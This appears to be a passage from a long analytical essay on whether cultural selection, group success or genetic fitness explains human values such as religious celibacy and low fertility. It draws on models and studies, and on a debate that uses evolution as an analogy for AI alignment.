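Ruth Mace, one of the researchers in the Tibetan study, later looked for the same pattern worldwide. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) searched ethnographic records of 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy in 51. Celibacy was clearly rarer where men could have several wives and tended to be more common where people inherited land, though the land result was less certain. Among societies with celibacy, monks tended to be more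 common where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family paid. In one South Korean province where daughters received large dowries, there were three times as many nunneries as monasteries.

We would expect these patterns if parents use monasteries to reduce competition between their children. However, Šaffa and colleagues assumed this competition without measuring it, and they counted celibacy as absent wherever the records did not mention it. Their results on who pays were also too uncertain to establish an effect.

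Religion explained about twice as much of the variation in whether societies had celibacy as shared ancestry, which the researchers estimated from similarities between languages. Most of the support for their predictions came from Buddhist and Christian societies. They found little institutional celibacy in Africa despite a long Christian presence, and suggest that brothers there competed less because land was plentiful. On this account, a religion makes celibacy available and honourable, and families take it up where it suits them. Dawkins's explanation would then still be partly right, since preaching and prestige may explain how the ideal reached a region, while family interests help to explain how many sons follow it.

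Micheletti and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a practice must be either cultural or adaptive. People learn it from others, but they can reject it if it does not benefit them. A family can make that choice within a few years, so this check on culture works far faster than genetic change. Šaffa and colleagues report that monasticism declined in Thailand in the 1960s after schooling became compulsory and new jobs made sons less dependent on their parents' property.

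### Harm as the price of imitation

Researchers from different schools disagree about how much a learned value can harm genetic fitness before something corrects it. *Applying evolutionary theory to human behaviour* (Brown and Richerson, 2014) compares three of these schools. Human behavioural ecologists, such as Mace, usually expect people to adjust well to present conditions. Evolutionary psychologists more often explain harmful behaviour by a mismatch between old drives and new surroundings. Researchers in cultural evolution add that people can learn harmful behaviour from one another, even in conditions like those their ancestors lived in.

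Boyd and Richerson's young farmer shows why genetic selection might tolerate copying habits that reduce the number of children people raise. He copies a prosperous neighbour's late marriage along with his crop rotation. Suppose the crop rotation would let him raise two more children, while late marriage would mean half a child fewer. Copying both gains him one and a half children. If he tested each habit first, he would avoid late marriage, but the time spent testing would mean one child fewer, so he would gain only one. Selection favours the man who copies everything, and late marriage persists along with the good farming.

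Rogers's 1988 article describes a simple model in which this advantage is limited. Some people find out for themselves what works, which takes effort, and others copy. Copying does well while copiers are rare, because most of the people they copy have up-to-date knowledge. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits, until they do no better than people who learn for themselves. Selection then keeps both learners and copiers in the population, and some people continue to follow customs that no longer suit their surroundings.

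But if marrying late reduced the farmer's number of children by more than one, the man who tested each habit would do better, and selection would favour more caution. The harm that imitation can do at equilibrium therefore depends on how much fitness people lose by avoiding it. This explains why people tolerate many small mistakes, but it is less convincing for a value that deprives its holders of most of their possible descendants, because selection would favour even a crude habit of resisting it.

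Boyd and Richerson can explain such a value only as the result of a delay in genetic adaptation. People may have inherited ways of learning that worked well when most of the people they could copy were relatives or neighbours with children, and genes have had little time to adjust to schools and mass media. The delay could last as long as culture keeps changing. If one harmful norm appeals to religious devotion and the next to professional ambition, a gene that protects people against the first may be useless against the second. Only a general reluctance to learn from outsiders would protect against both, but it would also cut people off from useful knowledge.

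Natural selection could act sooner against a norm that reduces fitness if the norm lasted for many generations and people already differed genetically in how readily they adopted it. This is why researchers disagree about whether descendants of large families will eventually reverse the fall in birth rates. People can reject norms much faster than selection can act, but they judge them by comfort, esteem and their children's prospects, and rarely by how many descendants they will have. Those preferences can lead people to reject a norm that reduces their fitness only where what they want still tends to increase it. A couple who stop sending sons to the monastery because there are now good jobs in town may also have fewer children because of those jobs.

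## When a second selector explains values and when it only relabels them

A vow of celibacy usually fails by the criterion of genetic fitness. It may still succeed by the criterion of cultural fitness, or because religious orders that demand it outlast orders that don't. If neither is true, someone could still choose survival as the criterion, since the vow has lasted a long time. With enough criteria to choose from, any lasting value will meet one of them. So a good match between people's values and a second selector is weak evidence that the selector produced those values.

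### The relabelling objection

TekhneMakre, Jacob Cannell's opponent in the dialogue about evolution, raised this problem in the comments on Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. If someone runs a large search, picks out an extreme result X and then says that "the search process was all along a search for X", misalignment becomes impossible by definition.

For example, engineers might use a program that tries out chip layouts and keeps those with the shortest delays. It eventually produces a chip that is very fast and very hot. An observer who saw only the chip could claim that the program had been searching for heat. Looking at how the program works would refute this. It compared delays and never measured temperature, so it would have thrown out a chip that was hot and slow.

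Another commenter pointed out that many criteria for what selection favoured fit the history of life so far equally well. Selection might have favoured copies of genes in DNA, copies in DNA or in accurate computer simulations, or copies in any material that does the same job. These criteria differ only in how they apply to a future in which people replace their DNA or upload their minds. The point counts against both sides, because people who insist on literal DNA and people who prefer a broader criterion are all choosing among criteria that fit the past.

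### Human numbers as the score

Cannell scores evolution's results by how many copies of human genes exist. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. He argues that for roughly the last 10,000 years human brains have done most to shape the world, and that they pursued whatever people wanted, which was only a proxy for genetic fitness. Since humans still score so highly, he concludes that any mismatch between what people wanted and genetic fitness must have had little effect.

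Cannell denies that his claim is true by definition, because he can describe what failure would have looked like. If intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, archaeologists should find the ruins of species that became clever and then died out, such as "intelligent dinosaurs". They have found none, so Cannell's criterion does more than relabel the result.

But the missing ruins are weak evidence. As a commenter pointed out, intelligence like ours may be rare, in which case there would be no ruins to find even if it usually ended in extinction. Cannell's standard for success is also very low. He would count a future with only a few million people as a partial success, including people who existed only in detailed simulations. Counting simulated people broadens the score from genes to the information in them, which makes the standard even easier to meet.

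A large population is also weak evidence of a species' goals. One commenter suggested measuring evolutionary success by a species' total body mass, and noted that cattle are the only mammals that outdo humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, and nobody would infer from this what cattle want. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre makes a similar argument about technology. People invent things for many reasons, and inventions give them the power to support a larger population. A species that wanted only to build temples would still improve its farming to feed the builders, and its population would grow. TekhneMakre argues that to find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they are not just gathering the means to do something else.

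TekhneMakre called the growth in human numbers temporary, and Cannell objected that this assumes a prediction. He is right, but the argument about technology doesn't depend on that prediction. Even if human numbers never fell, their growth could still be a by-product of other goals.

### Shares and totals

TekhneMakre also argues that natural selection doesn't favour large numbers, but genes that increase their *relative frequency*, their share of all the variants in the population. To show the difference, TekhneMakre imagines two genes. Animals with gene A reproduce slightly more than animals without it, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than other animals, but every copy helps the whole species reproduce.

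Suppose each animal has a single parent and, while A is rare, animals without it leave 1.1 offspring each. Carriers always leave 10 percent more than non-carriers, but the harm to everyone grows as A spreads. When half the animals carry A, non-carriers leave 0.95 offspring and carriers about 1.05. When all of them carry it, they leave 0.88 each. Carriers do better at every stage, so A takes over, and the population then shrinks by 12 percent per generation. A million animals would become about 1,700 after 50 generations. Gene B would disappear by the same logic, even though a population full of B carriers would be larger.

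TekhneMakre adds that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to expand, but that a growing species soon fills the available space.

The criterion of relative frequency gives a perfect score to a gene that reduces a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carry it. One commenter rejected the criterion as absurd for this reason, but it is absurd only if we assume selection aims at the survival of the species, and selection doesn't look ahead. Cannell called the choice of criterion a nitpick, because he thinks humans have succeeded by any reasonable one. He also replied that populations ruined by such genes may give way to others, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the body. Selection between populations can happen, although TekhneMakre thinks it contributed far less to human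 design than selection within the species did. It also acts on relative frequency, because when one population replaces another, the survivors' genes become a larger share of the total, whether or not the total grows.

### Existence as the criterion

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has proposed a much broader criterion. She accepts that people don't try to have as many children as they can, but argues that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By this standard, humanity may be doing remarkably well. She acknowledges that it could wipe itself out, but it could also spread to other galaxies and last for an extremely long time. She finds it striking that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago might lead to such an outcome.

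The writer Gwern replied that this is group selection restated in terms of existence. Selection favours individuals that do better than their rivals, even when they drive their whole group to extinction, as the carriers of gene A do. Price's equation also has no term that rewards a population for existing.

Gwern is right about genetic selection, but Grace was deliberately describing something wider. The wider version has a different problem because everything we could examine exists. Whatever survives counts as what selection favoured, whether humanity fills the galaxy or dies out and leaves bacteria. Grace could avoid this by specifying what has to last, such as human DNA or human values. She would then need to identify a process that had changed people's values according to how well they served that end, and existence in general is not such a process.

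Her surprise also has a simpler explanation. Staying alive and gathering resources help with almost any goal. A species whose drives had separated completely from genetic fitness might still spread to other stars because it wanted more music, knowledge or room.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction that helps separate causes from labels. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) explains that there is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* the trait only when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. A device that sorts marbles shows the difference. Its holes are round, so round marbles fall through and square ones don't. If all the round marbles happen to be red, only red marbles reach the bottom, but the device selects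 for roundness, since a round green marble would also have fallen through. *From Toys to Games* notes that the same can happen in living things, because linked traits sometimes spread together although only one of them helps their owner.

A value can spread because it accompanies something else that is selected for, as colour did with the marbles. When Boyd and Richerson's young farmer copied his prosperous neighbour's late marriage along with the crop rotation, there was cultural selection *of* late marriage but not *for* it. Culture explains why late marriage became common, but that doesn't mean late marriage is especially good at spreading. If the most prosperous neighbours had married young, the same habit of copying would have spread early marriage.

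Sober was answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who claimed that the theory of natural selection amounts to the banal truth that if a kind of creature flourishes, something about the creature or its situation must be responsible. That is a fair description of existence as a criterion, but Sober replied that biologists have models that specify in advance which traits selection will favour in which conditions. Ronald Fisher's 1930 model, for example, concerns a population that mates at random and in which sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. Selection then favours parents who produce equal numbers of each over parents who produce more daughters, because every child has one father and one mother, so if females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female.

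Sober calls statements about what causes selection *source laws* and statements about what selection does to a population *consequence laws*. Price's equation resembles a consequence law, so someone who claims that culture selected a value also has to explain why the people who held it had more influence.

### Who benefits?

People often infer what selected a custom from who gains by it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd shows that this treats several questions as one. In a herd of deer, the individual deer escapes predators or fails to, while the genes are what get copied. Who benefits in the long run is a separate question, as is whether the deer or the herd has the adaptation. Biologists once argued for group selection by pointing to behaviour that helped groups, but critics answered that a group can benefit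 by luck from something that evolved for another reason. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, even Dawkins's question about what an adaptation is "for the good of" combines the questions of who benefits and who has the adaptation.

Priestly celibacy might benefit a church because priests without children have no heirs to compete for its property. That benefit would explain the rule only if it led churches with celibate priests to grow, survive or be imitated more than other churches. If the rule spread because celibate priests reached more pupils, the benefit to the church was incidental.

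Dennett (1999) makes the same demand in *The Evolution of Culture*. "A benefit by itself is not explanatory", he writes, until someone shows how it helps something get copied. His example is an ant that keeps climbing to the top of a blade of grass but gains nothing by it. A parasitic worm in the ant's brain makes it climb, because the worm can reproduce only inside a sheep and sheep eat grass. Dennett suggests that cultural traits, too, may harm the people who carry them, help them or make no difference to them. *The Utility of the Meme Perspective* (Dennett, 2018) describes memes as having their own fitness, which is only indirectly related to their hosts' fitness.

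Dennett offers the meme's point of view as a way to compare explanations, and rightly says that it isn't a bold empirical claim. He writes that the memes that spread will be those that get copied "by hook or by crook", which could not be false. In reply to Edward Wilson's image of genes holding culture on a leash, he argues that culture can probably reach any set of practices we can imagine, including some that would end in extinction. If so, calling a value culturally fit without saying more rules nothing out. Dennett quotes a similar admission by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Their model of culture implies that humans should have more useless customs than other species do, but it can't explain why a particular custom arose in a particular place.

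### Four tests

To count as an explanation, a second selector has to do more than fit the values people turned out to have. Four tests distinguish an explanation from a new label.

*The criterion is stated in advance.* Researchers must be able to apply it without knowing which values became common. "When schooling expands, values that teachers hold more often than parents will become more common" meets this condition, but "Values that spread easily will spread" does not.

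*The second selector predicts something different from genetic fitness.* If people always had descendants in proportion to their influence, cultural selection would still occur, but it would favor the same values as genetic selection. Low fertility is the most important case where their predictions seem to differ.

*The process changed which values people hold.* Learners may have altered what they received, as Nettle's forgetful singers did, or people may have worked out that the value was a good idea. Either way, the value would meet a criterion for what spreads easily, even though selection had not made it common.

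*The feedback continued after conditions changed.* A process that has stopped can still explain where a value came from, but it no longer keeps the value in line with what the process selected for. If competition between groups once favoured courage in war but no longer does, courage may also have misgeneralized, from group success rather than genetic fitness. The feedback also has to be fast enough. When a commenter on Cannell's essay observed that natural selection still favours people who want children, another replied that this is no answer if human goals and powers change much faster than selection can correct them.

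| Criterion | Stated in advance? | Differs from genetic fitness? | Changed people's values? | Continued after conditions changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | Yes | It is the standard of comparison | Yes, for basic drives; doubtful for differences between neighbouring societies | Yes, but it needs many generations |
| Ease of spread | Only if someone specifies who learns from whom and what makes a value catch on | Yes, as with priestly celibacy | Plausible for fixed rules; hard to establish for opinions that people debate | Yes, and schools and mass media have probably strengthened it |
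| Group success | Yes, if "success" has a fixed meaning | Yes, as with monogamy for powerful men | Partial evidence from clans and herders | Conquest and extinction have weakened; imitation and migration continue |
| Existence | No | Only after someone specifies what must last | No separate process identified | Impossible to judge without such a process |

Genetic fitness doesn't fully explain human values, because its feedback is too slow to have kept up with contraception or universities. Ease of spread and group success can each explain a value, but only when someone makes the claim about that particular value and checks it. Existence can't explain any value, because saying that a value was selected for existing only restates that it exists.

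### One person, many cultural fitnesses

Cultural fitness, as El Mouden and colleagues define it, measures a person's influence on one trait, so a person has a separate cultural fitness for each trait and no single overall figure. Beethoven had high cultural fitness for music because he greatly influenced how later composers wrote, but presumably low cultural fitness for cookery because he had almost no influence on how anyone cooked.

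Most genes, unlike cultural traits, are passed on in the same way, through reproduction. If Beethoven had had five children, each would have inherited half his genes, whether those genes affected his hearing or his digestion. The number of offspring a person has is therefore a fairly good measure of how well nearly all of their genes spread. *Gene drives* are an exception, because they are passed to more than half of a carrier's offspring. Cultural traits can be passed on separately, since a composer's pupils can adopt his harmonies without adopting his opinions about food, marriage or God.

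Adding up a person's influence over all traits does not solve the problem, because the total depends on how much each trait counts, and the theory of cultural selection does not specify that. Suppose a teacher has five times the average influence on music and 0.4 times the average influence on views of marriage. If both traits count equally, her total is 2.7, which is above the average of 1. If views of marriage count for nine tenths and music for one tenth, her total is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.86, which is below average.

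Having many criteria also makes relabelling easier. Suppose there are five independent cultural criteria, such as appeal to the young, approval by prestigious people or usefulness to a group, and a value chosen at random has an even chance of meeting each one. The chance that it meets at least one is 31 in 32, or about 97 percent. Someone who looks through the list afterwards will almost always find one that the value meets.

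Fodor thought that if traits are selected for in many different ways, there can be no general theory of selection, just as there can be no general theory of how people get rich. Sober agreed that cases of selection may have little in common, but answered that a theory can describe many separate sets of conditions, each of which is enough to produce selection. The same answer can defend the claim that culture selected human values. If a researcher shows that teachers' prestige spread the ideal of long schooling, that explains why the ideal spread, even if prestige had nothing to do with the spread of monogamy.

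The claim that human values are *aligned* with culture is harder to defend, because culture has no single standard for a whole person or for human values in general. Genetic fitness does provide one, so it makes sense to ask how far a person falls short of it. When Cannell describes himself as increasingly aligned with criteria broader than DNA, part of the reason may be that broader criteria are easier to meet. The claim is definite only when it specifies a value and a group of learners. Even then, different criteria can give different results, as winning converts and keeping the sect alive did for the Shakers.

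## Low fertility as the test case between the selectors

People in rich societies could raise more children than almost any of their ancestors, yet most have one or two, or none. Genetic selection can't have favoured that choice directly unless having fewer children leads to more grandchildren. Cultural selection can favour it if people with small families have more influence. Competition between groups could select for or against it, depending on what makes a group successful.

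Demographers usually measure fertility by the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at each age at the current rate for women of that age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run, and more than half of all countries are below that. The European Union's rate fell from 1.38 in 2023 to 1.34 in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *EU birth rates fall to lowest level since 2001* (2026). At 1.34, and without migration, each generation is about 36 percent smaller than the one before.

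Global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement level, according to the abstract of a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

### What each account predicts

The accounts can all explain why fertility fell, but they differ on who has small families first, how the habit spreads and whether it lasts.

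| Account | Who cuts fertility first? | How does it spread? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drives meet contraception | People who can get reliable contraception | With access to contraception, whatever the neighbours do | Until genetic selection favours people who want more children |
| Children become costly | People with the most wages to lose, or the most to gain from schooling their children | With changes in wages, schooling and child survival | As long as the costs stay high |
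| Small-family values spread from person to person | People who compete for prestige, or who live among few relatives | Through teachers, colleagues and neighbours, even to people whose own costs have not changed | As long as people learn their values from more than their parents |
| Small families help groups | Members of groups that gain from having fewer, better-trained workers | Through imitation of rich societies and migration to them | Until shrinking numbers outweigh the gain |

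The cost-based account has two versions. Economists need only claim that parents weigh the number of children against other things they want. Some evolutionary anthropologists add that parents who have fewer children and invest more in each end up with more descendants. If they are right, small families don't conflict with genetic fitness.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) separates the origin of low fertility from its spread and its maintenance, because each may have a different cause. For example, landowners might start having fewer children to avoid dividing their farms, and their labourers, who have no land to divide, might then copy them.

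### How small families began

Richerson and Boyd proposed a cultural origin for low fertility in 1984. Far fewer people can become chief executives than parents, so people who want such a position have to compete with rivals who spend their twenties and thirties on study and work. Putting off having children gives them an advantage. Those who succeed become what Colleran calls "cultural parents", since many people see how they live and what they gave up. They can influence others without recommending small families. For example, a young employee who wants her manager's job can see that the manager had her only child at 38.

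People who delay having children can spread their values even if they are only slightly more visible than parents, but the argument requires careers that reward delay. Before fertility fell, wealthier people generally had more children than others, so ambition and large families could go together. The economy must have changed before ambition began to work against having children.

The rival account explains low fertility entirely by that economic change. Parents with a fixed sum to spend on education can spend twice as much on each child if they have two instead of four. Where wages depend on schooling, this difference matters far more than it did on a farm. Children also take time, and mothers who could earn high wages give up the most income to care for them. This explains why educated people had small families first, without assuming that people copied one another.

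Recent figures fit this explanation less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the latest declines are concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, who should lose less in wages by having children. They conclude that none of the usual explanations can account for the pattern. In passages that Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, they settle on changed preferences and social norms "more by elimination than by conviction", then suggest that modern life is a broader cause because it makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. They also point out that small changes in behaviour can have large effects because people can't have half a child. If five women in every ten have one child instead of two, average fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

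Contraception explains how people avoid having more children than they want, but not why they want so few. Colleran notes that couples relied heavily on withdrawal during many historical fertility declines. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't, perhaps because some use it to space births. The number of children people say they want has also fallen. In *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues cite surveys showing that the average ideal number of children among younger people in German-speaking countries had dropped to about 1.7. Among women in Hong Kong aged 18 to 27, it fell from 1.8 in 1991 to 1.5 in 2011.

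A defender of the misgeneralization account can accept all this. If genes gave people drives rather than a wish for a particular number of children, then once people can satisfy those drives separately, the number depends on how much time and money they want for other things. This explains well why people *can* come to want small families, but it does less to explain why the ideal family size in Hong Kong fell within twenty years, long after contraception had become available there.

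### Do small families have more descendants later?

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested the idea that having fewer children increases long-term genetic fitness. They used official records of education, income and births to follow the families of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 over four generations.

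If one couple has two children and another has four, the first couple will have as many grandchildren only if their children have, on average, twice as many children each. To match the larger family in descendants, the smaller one would need better schooling and a larger inheritance to double the next generation's fertility, or to give an advantage that builds up over later generations.

In Sweden, Goodman and colleagues found the economic advantage of small families but not the genetic one. Descendants of people with few children did better at school and in their careers, especially if the family was already well off. But they did not have more children to make up for there being fewer of them, and people who had more children also had more descendants several generations later.

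Families with few children differ from others in more than size, and a peaceful country with generous public services may be a poor place to look for the benefits of inherited wealth. Colleran describes a theory that wealthy lineages gain their advantage in rare disasters, when poorer families die out, which data on four generations in Sweden could not show. However, researchers who tried to model this found it extremely difficult to make small, late-breeding families outcompete others, and Colleran knew of no evidence that low fertility leads to more descendants in later generations.

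The Swedish result is strong evidence against the view that small families serve genetic fitness, but it helps less in choosing between the other explanations. Parents may have followed an old desire for their children to have high status, which used to bring more grandchildren and no longer does. That would be a clear case of misgeneralization. Or they may have learned from people they admired that a good parent has two children and sends both to university. Both explanations predict successful children and fewer descendants, so telling them apart requires evidence about how small families spread.

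### Mothers, friends and advice

*Influences on communication about reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2007) offers a theory of the spread of low fertility that doesn't depend on prestige. It starts from the fact that relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children, while friends and colleagues do not. A mother may therefore give her daughter a little more encouragement to have a baby than a friend would. In a village full of relatives, such encouragement helps to maintain norms that favour large families. As people move away for school and work, they hear less of it, and other norms develop, which can limit family size without mentioning it. For example, if people come to believe that every child needs a bedroom, a couple who can afford only three bedrooms will stop at two children.

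Newson and colleagues tested the first step with an online role-play. Their 2006 draft describes 379 women, aged from 25 to over 75, about 80 percent of them British. The researchers recruited them through the University of Exeter, libraries, websites and the newsletter of the BBC radio programme *Woman's Hour*. Each woman read one of 16 versions of a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara was either Nicola's mother or her friend, and Nicola was in her early twenties or early thirties. Nicola had a husband who would help in two of the four storylines, a dying husband in the third and no partner in the fourth. Each participant wrote Barbara's reply and then gave her own opinion.

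Participants' own opinions differed with the role they had played. When Nicola was in her twenties and had a husband who could help, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about 2.2 times as high for women who had played her mother as for women who had played her friend. When her husband was dying, the odds were about 0.3 times as high. The "mothers" thus paid more attention to whether Nicola could raise a child successfully. The difference between the two situations was statistically clear, but the 2.2 figure alone was compatible with no effect.

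The theory concerns what people tell one another, but the experiment gives little support for an effect on what they say. The role had no significant effect on the replies that participants wrote for Barbara, only a third of which gave a clear answer. Newson and colleagues suggest that private beliefs influence what people say over time, which is reasonable but untested. Existing norms had a much larger effect. The odds of a more favourable reply were about a tenth as high when Nicola had no partner as when her husband was dying, although she would raise the child without its father in both cases.

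Newson and colleagues argue that even a slight bias can transform a society's norms over several generations. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a large-family norm, and *A* the share of influence on young people that comes from parents, the rest coming from non-parents. *B*_P is the chance that a parent with a small-family norm nevertheless teaches the large-family one, and *B*_N is the chance that a non-parent makes the opposite change. If everyone has the same number of children, the transmission rules in their model give the next generation's share as

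*p*′ = *p* + *A* *B*_P (1 − *p*) − (1 − *A*) *B*_N *p*.

If the two biases are equally strong, the share settles at *A*. If parents have 80 percent of the influence, 80 percent of people end up holding the large-family norm. If parents' influence then falls to 30 percent, support for the norm eventually falls to 30 percent too. The size of the biases affects only how long this takes. With both at 0.1, the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth each generation, so halving it takes between six and seven generations. Fertility in most countries fell much faster than that.

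Genetic fitness makes the process harder still, because people who hold the large-family norm have more children to teach. Suppose parents have 30 percent of the influence and both biases are 0.1. If large-family people have 10 percent more children than others, support for their norm settles at about 54 percent in the model. If they have twice as many, it settles at about 93 percent. A weak bias can therefore erode a norm only when people who give it up have only slightly fewer children. The theory can explain a fall from six children to two only if the biases are strong or people with small families have extra influence for some other reason, such as prestige.

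### When people live longer

Wodarz and colleagues build that extra influence into their model and ask what happens when death rates fall. In most countries, mortality fell before fertility did. The model divides people into fast and slow reproducers. Children take after their parents, but adults can also switch, and more switch from fast to slow than the other way because slow reproducers have more social influence. In the simplest version, the numbers of fast and slow reproducers, *x*_f and *x*_s, change at the rates

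d*x*_f/d*t* = *r*_f *x*_f *W* − *d* *x*_f − *β* *x*_f *x*_s/*K*

d*x*_s/d*t* = *r*_s *x*_s *W* − *d* *x*_s + *β* *x*_f *x*_s/*K*.

*r*_f and *r*_s are the two birth rates when there is plenty of room, *d* is the death rate, and *β* is the net advantage of slow reproducers in winning converts. *K* is the largest population the environment can hold, and *W* = 1 − (*x*_f + *x*_s)/*K* is the share of room left. As the population grows, *W* falls and so do births.

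One of their simulations sets *β* at 0.01 and uses birth rates that amount to 80 births per 1,000 people for fast reproducers and 64 for slow reproducers, or four fifths as many. The equations above also give the outcome for a small minority of slow reproducers in a population of fast reproducers that has reached a stable size, so that births equal deaths. If 50 people in 1,000 die each year, fast reproducers have 50 births per 1,000 and slow reproducers have 40. The minority falls behind by 10 per 1,000 a year and gains only about 4 converts per 1,000, so it dies out. If only 5 people in 1,000 die each year, the birth rates are 5 and 4. The minority then falls behind by just 1 per 1,000 a year and gains about 9 converts per 1,000, so its norm spreads.

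The result depends on crowding, because a lower death rate does not help slow reproducers in a population that grows without limit. Wodarz and colleagues address this with a version in which settlements fill up and people start new ones, so the total population can keep growing. In their simulations, fertility falls substantially within one to three generations. The simulations show that cultural transmission can work fast enough, but they do not show that it did, since in one main simulation the researchers chose the numbers so that average reproduction would halve in about three generations.

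Another version lets people adopt any rate of reproduction, not just one of two. When death rates are low enough, average fertility can keep falling until the population dies out, because nothing in the copying process stops the decline at replacement level.

The fact that mortality falls before fertility is only weak evidence for the model, because the cost account predicts the same order. Parents who expect every child to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. The model's crucial assumption is that slow reproducers have more influence, and Wodarz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand this well.

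### Evidence that people copy small families

Models published from 2004 onwards made a more distinctive prediction. In one by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, parents pass on a high regard for education. As average education rises, young people learn more from teachers and other unrelated adults, and a preference for small families spreads through the same contacts. In a later model by Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues, people with little education can acquire the preference from better educated groups nearby. Groups that acquire it later should therefore have less schooling when their fertility falls than the first groups did.

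Colleran and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 22 Polish communities in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014). Women with little education had fewer children than expected when they lived among educated neighbours, and average education in the community was more strongly related to the decline than a woman's own education was. Neighbours' schooling should make little difference if education lowers fertility only by making a woman's own time more valuable.

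This is better evidence for cultural selection than the fall in fertility itself, and the theory came before the data. Costs could still explain part of the result, because places with many educated people may have different jobs or higher expectations of what parents should spend, and the researchers could not measure all such differences. Colleran warns in her review that differences between communities can often be interpreted either way. A 2013 study by Mary Shenk and colleagues compared the explanations in rural Bangladesh and found stronger support for economic ones.

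Colleran suggests that the stage of the decline may explain such disagreements. Researchers have had trouble finding social transmission in populations where fertility has only begun to fall, but have found strong signs of it where the decline is further along. Costs may thus give the first families a reason to have fewer children, and having a small family may then come to be seen as respectable. The recent declines among poorer and less educated women fit this sequence.

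Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also raise a problem for the prestige account. They expect that richer and more educated people will come to have more children than others in the same country. If that happens, copying successful people should start to raise fertility. If fertility stays low even among people whose most admired neighbours have three children, something other than prestige must be keeping it low.

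### Will large families take over?

Values that reduce fertility are at a disadvantage because their holders have few children to teach. Suppose that 5 percent of couples belong to a group that averages four children, while other couples average 1.5, and that everyone marries within their group and stays in it. The group makes up half the population after three generations. If 40 percent of its children leave each generation and adopt small families, its share is only about 14 percent after three generations, though still growing.

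Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this contest in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). People from large families tend to have large families themselves, and studies have found this correlation to be substantial and increasing. In the first version of the model, children mostly inherit their parents' preferences. Fertility falls as everyone open to a new way of life adopts it, then rises again because the children of people who resisted it make up a growing share of the population.

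In the second version, new ways of life keep appearing. A daughter of religious parents may resist the appeal of a career but not of travel, and her own daughter may resist both but prefer something that does not exist yet. Low fertility can persist as long as culture produces new alternatives to large families faster than resistance to the old ones can spread. Genetic selection faces the same difficulty, so the equilibrium that El Mouden and colleagues derived may remain far off.

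Genes seem to be responding, but slowly. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, using a score that adds up many gene variants associated with longer schooling. People with higher scores had fewer children, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, so the real change may be several times faster. Even at that rate, a large genetic change would take centuries, whereas fertility can halve in a generation.

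Religious minorities can grow much faster than that. The classic example is the Hutterites, who live in shared farming colonies in North America. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in 1953 that Hutterite women who had finished having children had more than ten on average, and that the population had grown from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950. The Amish, who restrict modern technology and usually end formal schooling at about 14, grew from about 178,000 people in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. At that rate, there would be more Amish in roughly two centuries than there are people in the United States today.

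High-fertility groups such as the Amish fit the cultural account well. They share a country and access to medicine with people who have small families, but their children learn mostly from relatives and other members. Colleran points out that these groups block change in family size while accepting some useful technology from outside. Few Amish teenagers have a teacher or employer whose career would give them a reason to delay marriage. Costs matter too, since Amish families don't have to pay for university, but they avoid that expense by following a norm.

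A two-century projection assumes that the norm will last. Hutterite fertility has already fallen a long way since Eaton and Mayer's time, although the colonies remain separate. As the Amish outgrow the available farmland, more of them work for outsiders. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) nevertheless argue that inherited differences in fertility will eventually raise birth rates and make the world's population larger than the United Nations expects. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) reply that inheritance is not enough. A hypothetical group whose couples have four children and keep 60 percent of them retains 2.4 children per couple, enough to grow. If it keeps only half, it retains two per couple and shrinks slowly. Its share of the population still rises because everyone else shrinks faster, but the total population continues to decline.

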